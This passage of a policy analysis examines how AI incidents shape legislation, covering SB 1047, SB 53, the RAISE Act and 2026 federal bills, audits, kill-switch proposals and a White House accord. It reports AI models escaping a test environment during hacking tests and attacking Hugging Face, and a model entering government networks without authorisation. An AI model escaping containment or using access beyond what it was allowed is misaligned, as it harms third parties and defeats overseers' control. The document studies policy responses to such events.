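The same law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and border control, from August 2026 to December 2027. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The Grok scandal thus led to a new protection for Europeans against one abuse, in a law that delayed much broader protections. Members voted on the whole package, so the vote totals do not show how many would have accepted the delay without the ban.

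### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, was not a response to any particular disaster. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train. Its most disputed clause required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill went much further than the EU's AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS.

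Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. He argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which emphasised transparency and recommended outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. By then Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, was promoting a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

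SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom's veto message had criticised the earlier bill for covering only the largest models, and SB 53 has the same gap. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An early draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators removed that clause. The cost to companies therefore probably mattered more to the bill's success than the gap Newsom had criticised.

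New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Revisions brought the final version close to California's law. The table, drawn from CSIS, shows what the sponsors gave up.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Absent | Absent |
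| Duties for companies that supply computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Required | Developer must disclose whether it uses them | Developer must disclose whether it uses them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also dropped an initial audit requirement after fierce opposition. An earlier version of that act covered "distilled" models, which developers train cheaply on the output of larger ones, but this clause was later removed. CSIS thinks the clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low reported cost had caused alarm in January 2025.

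The laws passed largely because they required what most leading companies already did. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law while legislators were discussing these bills, and the proposal resembles the laws they enacted. But existing practice is a low standard. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for capabilities that could help biological or cyber terrorism.

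The laws may also miss important models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, from two developers. Anthropic's Mythos was not on the list, although its ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House that April. Epoch relies on estimates, so a model missing from the list may still be above the threshold.

Mythos also shows what a government may do when a model causes alarm without an identifiable victim. The White House considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for review before release, but the order it issued in June made submission voluntary.

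Publicised incidents were some part of the background to the state laws. News of OpenAI's agreements with departing employees broke in May 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, and gave legislators a reason to protect whistleblowers, but the bill still failed. Bargaining does not always weaken a law. By June 2026, Illinois had approved SB 315, a frontier AI bill that kept compulsory outside evaluation.

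### Do identifiable victims make laws move faster?

These cases suggest that incidents with identifiable victims, especially children, lead quickly to narrow laws, while laws on catastrophic risk advance through bargaining. SB 243, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the nudification bans each address roughly the harm that people had just seen, and none requires frontier developers to guard against catastrophe.

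The evidence on speed is weaker. SB 243 took 355 days from the first news report, and Wiener took about a year after the veto to get a new frontier law signed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took much longer than either. Britain moved fastest, using an offence already on the statute book. As in 1885, speed seems to have depended more on having a text ready than on the kind of victim.

Children were important in the American cases, but the British offence that came into force in February 2026 concerns images of adults. Despite the deaths of children, SB 243 still went through bargaining and lost its outside audits in the same month that SB 53 reached its final form without them. The reasons were probably similar, since audits cost companies money and give outsiders access to their systems.

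A simpler explanation is that narrow laws pass more easily, whatever prompts them. Large technology companies could endorse the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it didn't affect most of their business, and SB 53 passed after Wiener narrowed his demands. Separating the effect of victims from that of narrowness would require a broad law that followed a child's death, or several narrow bills that had no victim behind them and failed, which can't be found among the laws that passed.

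Earlier incidents with victims had little visible effect on federal policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. Nearly 96% of these events were economic, technical or geopolitical, such as a technical advance or a foreign military programme. The rest were protests, scandals and disasters. Only 10 documents mentioned any of these, although the period included wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars.

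Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics, but mostly as a general consideration and rarely in connection with actual events. Schiff used a much looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's and did all the coding himself. His documents also came mainly from executive agencies, so the same incidents may have influenced legislators without appearing in them. Still, if victims reliably led to policy changes, one would expect the 2,300 pages to mention more of them.

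### Was the window after ChatGPT too small?

The release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 put AI on the political agenda without any disaster. Over the next two years, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and the EU added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which it was already negotiating. OpenAI itself called for the government to license powerful models.

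Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this policy window had been too small for the ambitions of safety advocates, who were trying to regulate systems that did not yet exist. Such rules impose paperwork and reporting immediately, while their benefit is preventing a future disaster, which nobody sees. To win support, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, and some lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models were less useful for making pathogens than officials had come to believe. SB 1047 also gave its opponents a reason to organise, and Leicht expected them to be more effective the next time.

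He would have used the window to build institutions. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes to test models, and these met little resistance because they imposed few burdens. Once they were known for their expertise, their advice would be influential when the risks became more concrete.

Events since Leicht's essay have partly supported him. The Trump administration kept the American institute but dropped "safety" from its name. In 2026 the institute agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Leicht was too pessimistic about legislation, since California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws within 13 months of his essay. But the laws' sponsors succeeded by asking for much less, which is close to what he had recommended. SB 1047 may have helped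 them, because its failure led to the expert report and made SB 53 look moderate.

Leicht's advice to wait assumes that danger will grow gradually and that smaller harms will persuade the public along the way. He acknowledged that his argument is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly. In that case, an early, unpopular attempt at regulation might be the only one possible before serious harm occurs.

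### Why federal AI bills failed

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 AI bills proposed in Congress from 2017 to August 2025 for *Why is there no AI Safety Law in the United States?*. Congress passed three, none of them on AI safety, and voted down one. Another 89 stalled in committee, and 26 saw no action after being introduced. Others expired or reached the calendar for a floor vote but never got one. Nearly all of the bills failed without being voted down, as the British bills of 1883 and 1884 had.

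Khan and colleagues report that 4.23% of AI bills reached a final decision, compared with 6.25% of all bills, though their own counts for AI bills give four out of 150, or 2.7%. They blame committees and party leaders, and propose dedicated AI committees. Both figures for AI bills are below the rate for all bills, but that rate is so low that how Congress treats bills in general must explain most of the result.

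They also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, but this may be due to chance because they tested 12 factors at once. The usual correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The p-value they report for sponsors is 0.027, which is not significant unless they had already corrected it.

Their collection is probably far from complete. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed a different set of 150 AI-related bills, all from one Congress (2023–2024).

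## What happened to AI bills in the US Congress after the incidents of 2026?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the frontier AI bills that members introduced or revived after the July and September incidents. About 140 days had passed since the first incident became public, compared with 39 days between Stead's first article and royal assent. Over those months, legislators wrote stricter bills, and President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, got six companies to promise outside audits.

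The counts in the table start from Friday 17 July. That was the end of the working week in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The news may have come out up to four days earlier.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | 6 | House members introduce the "kill switch" bill and the FRONTIER Act |
| 10 September | 55 | A bipartisan Senate bill appears to be days away |
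| 14 September | 59 | Trump posts that AI destroying humanity is a hoax |
| 29 September | 74 | The Senate talks are at a standstill, and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 16 October | 91 | Anthropic's draft bill leaks |
| 3 November | 109 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November | 125 | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| 3 December | 139 | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, and a White House task force sets dates for audits |
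| 31 December | 167 | The six companies' deadline for hiring auditors |
| 3 January 2027 | 170 | This Congress ends |

### Proposals that predated the July incident

Legislators already had draft legislation to work with. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced a lot of criticism over that clause. On 2 June Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

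Three Democrats who led their party's AI commission in the House rejected the draft on the day it appeared. They wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). One of the three was Ted Lieu of California, who sponsored the kill switch bill seven weeks later. House Democrats thus disagreed about which text to support before any incident had drawn attention to the subject, whereas in 1885 there was only one bill.

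Congress also had little time. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reported that, as of 21 July, both chambers were due to work on only 33 of the year's remaining days. It also mentioned a reported meeting on 20 July between Trump and Senate Republicans who were trying to advance a package of AI measures. Trump opposed regulation, but not every kind of AI legislation.

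### The Hugging Face incident and two bills on one day

The agent that compromised part of Hugging Face's systems turned out to be running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. The models had left a test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening the protections around its training and tests. The incident is closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than Stead's articles are, because it was sudden and nobody had planned it to influence a bill. But the victim was a technology company, and there was no parent who could testify before a committee, as Megan Garcia had in California.

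On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill. It would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without the switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

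It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident that preceded it. The sponsors left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to decide which companies, models and incidents the law would apply to, and one of the models involved in the July incident was not on the market. A shutdown order can limit damage, but it does little to stop the first intrusion because it comes after someone has noticed the problem. The news was only days old, so the sponsors had probably worked out most of the bill beforehand.

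Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. Its requirements varied with the developer's size and included independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Although the timing could suggest otherwise, the incident is unlikely to have caused this bill, because it came from the leaders of the June effort and covered some of the same ground.

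### Coxon's resignation and the September talks

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Several other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke out. A person who resigns publicly can choose when to do it, as a publisher can choose when to release an exposé.

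Within days, senators from both parties were working on a safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft included a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state laws.

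Members with older proposals also used the incidents to promote them. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter, which Solender obtained, they wrote that swarms of AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Lieu promoted the kill switch bill in public, and privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. Obernolte and Trahan were pressing for the FRONTIER Act. In Kingdon's terms, at least four policy entrepreneurs were trying to couple four different proposals to the same alarm.

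Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had already put forward several bipartisan AI proposals and was working on more. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published on 13 September, he asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and favoured putting independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act 81 days later.

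It is hard to say whether the July accident or the September warnings did more to move the Senate. Solender traced several new bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees went public, but Hawley and Blumenthal gave the attacks as their reason. Congress is also usually away in August, so some of the response to July would have surfaced in September anyway. On 16 September, campaigners wrote to Senate leaders asking for action on the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts "taken together". The letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), had signatories as varied as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government to set safety standards, require independent audits and leave strong state laws in place.

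Republican leaders resisted new regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that would end after the election. The next day Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and compared the claim with the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

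By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying their talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. He said the two sides did not yet agree on the bill, so the committee could take it up only in the lame-duck session. The standstill came 19 days after the first report of momentum. In July 1885, Cross and Hicks-Beach had delayed Stead's bill for slightly longer, but they had already promised to pass it.

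Senator Kennedy's separate kill switch proposal did no better, since Newsweek found such bills still in committee in December.

### The accord of 29 September

A few hours after the report that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump met technology executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". (Reports from December list SpaceX in place of xAI.) The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the commitments as voluntary.

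Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and asked Congress to write the new name into law. The same day, the *New York Times* weakened the case for self-policing by reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The signatories and officials disagreed about the accord's purpose. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, implying that little more was needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". The text could support either view because it referred vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the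 commitments binding.

### Incident reports and auditors

The White House may have gone further ten days later. On 9 October it ordered all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary. The summary says the order was a response to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had entered government networks without authorisation. It adds that a federal "Superintelligence Force" would oversee the rule, but that the penalties were unclear. An automated summary is weak evidence for such an important order. If the summary is accurate, a third incident led to a compulsory federal rule faster than the first two had led to even an agreed Senate bill.

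On 3 December, officials from the White House's AI task force, the "SI Force", which is chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the accord's six signatories. The White House confirmed the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, and hire an external auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

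These were the accord's first dates, and they came 65 days after the signing. The accord still has no penalty for missing them. A company can also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, which is much easier than giving that auditor enough access to find a serious problem.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*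 (2026).

The court requirement puts the burden of proof on officials. Under Anthropic's text, a developer could sell a model unless officials quickly won a case, and the developer might hold most of the evidence of danger. Under a licensing system, the developer has to satisfy the regulator first, so any delay keeps the model off the market. Courts do protect developers from arbitrary orders, which was a reasonable concern after the government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models that June.

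### The polls and the midterm elections

Polls that autumn found that most Americans were worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In December, Newsweek cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

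These polls were taken after the July incident, so on their own they cannot show that it changed anyone's mind. Senators also cannot tell from support for "guardrails" whether voters want licences, audits or a kill switch, or what they would give up to get them. Support for background checks on gun buyers was about as high after Sandy Hook, and that measure was much more specific, but the bill still fell six votes short.

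Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since candidates may talk about an issue that changes few votes. Transformer also thought the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely, because of who would run Congress from January. A routine election may therefore have opened a wider political window than either incident did, as Howlett's findings on Canada would suggest.

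### The three bills of late 2026

On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs was still using the July incident as an argument four months later, complaining of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer said the three were still asking experts for advice on the text and working with the relevant committees (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act by then.

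*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
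| Main condition | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would require companies to test a model before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. A model can cause harm before it is on sale, as one of the models involved in the July incident did. But those models escaped during a test, so requiring more tests would not have been enough to prevent the incident without a secure test environment. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would presumably let a company in Hugging Face's position claim damages.

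The same bill is the first to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's renamed AI safety institute, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would build their successors without people directing the work.

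Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Even if the next Congress passed the bill on its first day, most requirements would not apply to companies until July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face incident. Hashim and colleagues welcome all three bills and like this one best, but they call the delay its biggest problem. The regulator would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but until those standards existed, the emergency powers would leave much to the secretary's judgement.

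### How the bills changed on state laws

The position on pre-emption reversed within six months. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In July, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

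The shift partly reflects who was writing the bills. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but was not on the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking. A Democrat writing alone can leave state laws in place without a Republican partner's agreement. The main exception is Maloy, a Republican who had her own reasons for wanting the same thing. She said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The campaigners had asked Senate leaders in September for a federal minimum that left room for state laws, and the election then strengthened the party more inclined to grant it.

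Without pre-emption, the new bills may lose support from companies, which would have to follow stricter federal rules as well as the state ones. They may also lose support from Republican senators whose votes the sponsors need to end debate.

### Which veto points held

None of these bills was rejected in a final vote. The first obstacle in the Senate was the Commerce Committee. Cruz, its chairman, would not hold a markup (the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it) without an agreement with Democrats. Republicans had a majority on the committee, so he could probably have sent a bill to the floor without Democratic support. But it would have needed 60 votes there to end debate, so that rule affected the bill while it was still in committee.

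In the House, the obstacle was the Speaker's control of the timetable. Even if Cruz and Klobuchar had agreed on a text in mid-September and the Senate had passed it at once, the House would have left for its recess without voting on it. Either the failure of the talks or the Speaker's decision alone was therefore enough to prevent a law before the election.

Trump never had to use his veto, but his post of 14 September may have influenced the talks, because a Republican senator had less reason to accept an unpopular compromise if the president was likely to reject it. Cruz gave no direct evidence of this and blamed the lack of agreement between the parties. In 1885 the ministers who controlled the timetable changed their position three days after Stead's first article, and no one else with the power to stop the bill wanted to do so. In 2026 a similar change of mind by Johnson, Cruz or Trump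 alone would not have been enough.

After the election, another scandal involving AI companies took up time and attention that the AI safety bills needed before 3 January. In the first week of December, both chambers held angry hearings on whether a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the Senate Banking Committee planned to question the Commerce Secretary on 17 December.

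Democrats will control the committees and the timetable in both chambers from January, which removes the two obstacles that mattered most in September. A contested bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act needs far more Republican support than one sponsor to pass.

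### Did the White House replace legislation or prepare for it?

The government could already act against a model without a new law. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. It had acted quickly, but export controls were a clumsy way to deal with a safety problem, which is a good argument for the more specific powers in the later bills.

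A president who can restrict a model by order, or get companies to sign a pledge, can respond to public alarm without Congress, which makes it easier for legislators to wait. In 1885, Salisbury's ministers could have told the police to enforce existing law more vigorously, as some critics wanted, but only Parliament could raise the age of consent.

Talks on the Senate bill had stalled before the companies signed the accord, which is evidence against the claim that the accord killed the bill. Senators may have known that an agreement was coming, but Cruz and Klobuchar were publicly blaming their own disagreements. Interest in legislation continued after the accord, and the strictest bills appeared in the next ten weeks, though the accord may have reduced the pressure on Republicans to support them. Sacks's reaction shows how opponents could in future argue that companies have already accepted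 audits and need no law.

There is also some evidence that executive action made it easier for Congress to legislate. Hashim and colleagues think that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Both that bill and the revised FRONTIER Act depend on independent evaluators, and the accord's deadline means that such firms will work for all six companies for the first time. California and New York passed their frontier laws largely by requiring what leading developers already did, and Congress may find compulsory audits easier to accept once the companies are paying for voluntary ones.

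Voluntary audits could also set a low standard that later legislators find hard to raise. The public has had little chance to judge the government's own reviews. On 9 September, campaigners asked Trump to publish the framework for the reviews he had ordered in June, which officials were keeping confidential, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The accord's audits will be of limited use in designing a law if their methods and findings also stay secret.

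For now, the White House measures fill a gap that Congress left, but they are easier to reverse than a statute. A later president could drop the accord, and a company could withdraw from it without breaking any law.

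## What should be ready before the next incident?

Every AI bill still before Congress lapses on 3 January 2027, so sponsors must decide what to bring back and when to press for it. Some writers on AI policy would prepare now for the next publicised incident. Others doubt that incidents lead to good laws, or prefer to legislate in quiet periods or just after elections.

### Preparing for a crisis

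In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that existing proposals and relationships determine almost everything Congress enacts after a crisis. The terms of the 2008 bank rescue grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the financial collapse. A federal commission published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations nine months before news of the SolarWinds hack broke in 2020, and Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. On this view, safety advocates should get to know congressional staff, circulate their description of the problem early, and write proposals short enough to start a negotiation.

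As gabsherm acknowledges, the successful proposals came through relationships inside government, which most advocacy groups lack. The examples also include only cases in which a law passed. Legislators had several AI proposals ready in July 2026, and Congress has enacted none of them. One difference is that the Treasury put forward a single text, whereas at least four AI proposals were competing for attention by September 2026.

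### Doubts about warning shots

People who worry about AI often speak of a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that would persuade governments to prevent a larger one. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development. In *Warning shots probably wouldn’t change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that COVID-19 had already tested the idea. The pandemic had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and he thought advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected restricting AI to be harder, because only a few researchers had a stake in gain-of-function research, while enormous economic interests favoured rushing ahead with AI.

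Commenters replied with examples of government action, including the responses to the September 2001 attacks and the Y2K computer bug, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured former Soviet weapons. One said they had found British officials easy to influence during the pandemic. Another said that activists normally expect a significant law to take six to ten years, with failures along the way. The 2022 gun law, which passed more than nine years after Sandy Hook, fits that timetable.

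A defender of Soares answered that AI was a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever had. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as success. Compulsory audits prompted by an incident would be a victory for many of the campaigners who wrote to the Senate in September 2026, but would fall far short of what Soares thinks is necessary.

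*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, argues that a warning shot works only if the event is likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be available. People could easily fail to blame AI for a pandemic it helped start, since scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from. A cyberattack could lead governments to buy more AI for defence. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

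The July incident met some of these criteria. It was sudden, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. But nobody was hurt, and legislators had not agreed on a response.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the public has to understand the danger before an event can serve as a warning. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals would at first blame power cuts or faulty software, and much of the public would have moved on by the time investigators found the cause. A reply to her piece quotes the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The reaction to the July incident gives this view some support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the hack was new, and asks why this one had such an effect.

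### Quiet periods and elections

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now and building up the government's ability to act later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly favours starting with transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with changes in AI. Both approaches suit a quiet period, when legislators have time to consider what they do not know.

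*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma, since the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

State legislators have shown that they can act in a quiet period. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It was the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But in a quiet period almost no one but the companies may be paying attention, and sponsors may have to accept their terms. Wiener and the sponsors of the RAISE Act gave up compulsory audits.

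Election dates are known in advance. In early 2026, Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that deadlock would last until the midterms, followed by a brief window for legislation once the new Congress had met. He expected the window to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates would start building their campaigns. Politicians who want to campaign on a problem have a reason not to solve it first, and a bipartisan compromise makes the issue less useful to candidates in both parties.

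He was right about the deadlock, though he did not foresee the incidents that tested it. He also warned that the coming window might produce a poor law, because legislators would care more about doing something than about what they did. They might trade broad pre-emption for rules on a few current harms. He advises working on the bills that politicians already want. For instance, a child-safety bill could require tests for manipulative or flattering behaviour instead of age checks, and those tests would also help with more capable models.

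### What preparation consists of

Sponsors first need a complete draft that lawyers outside the drafting team have checked for flaws. In 1885 MPs had to fix Labouchere's custody clause during the debate. Sponsors also need a cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office usually publishes one only after a committee has approved a bill, which is late if the window for passing it lasts a few weeks. For a bill like the SAFE AI Act, which would put government staff inside AI companies, someone would also have to work out whether the government could hire enough qualified people.

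Supporters then have to agree on definitions. They can easily test a definition by applying it to past incidents, including near misses, and seeing which it leaves out. California's legislators had set the reporting threshold too high to cover the attack on Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet it. Wiener told the same outlet that Newsom should have accepted the stronger original bill.

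A federal bill needs sponsors from both parties, who should settle their hardest disagreements, such as whether to override state laws, before an incident puts them under pressure. They also need to agree in advance with the committee chair and party leaders on how the bill will reach the floor. Attaching the text to a larger bill may not work. Leicht notes that supporters of overriding state laws tried this with the annual defence bill in autumn 2025 and failed.

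Finally, supporters need evidence that other people can check. A committee vouched for Stead's articles within weeks, but a jury later rejected a central part of his best-known story. Anyone checking an AI company's account of an accident would need the company's logs, and preferably access to the model.

Opponents of regulation can prepare in the same way, and they have more people to do it. According to gabsherm, there are more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. Leicht thought supporters of pre-emption had the best chance if they attached it to a child-safety bill, which few members would want to oppose in an election year. State gun laws show that opponents of regulation can succeed after an incident, since the clearest effect of mass shootings was that Republican legislatures loosened restrictions.

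### Limiting the harm of haste

Legislators who expect to act quickly can write a bill so that their mistakes do less damage. The simplest precaution is to keep it narrow, which leaves less to argue about and get wrong. But a narrow bill may fit the last incident but not the next one. A short bill also isn't always narrow. The kill switch bill of July 2026 had only 15 pages, according to the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, a small fraction of the length of June's discussion draft, yet it let a federal agency decide what it would cover.

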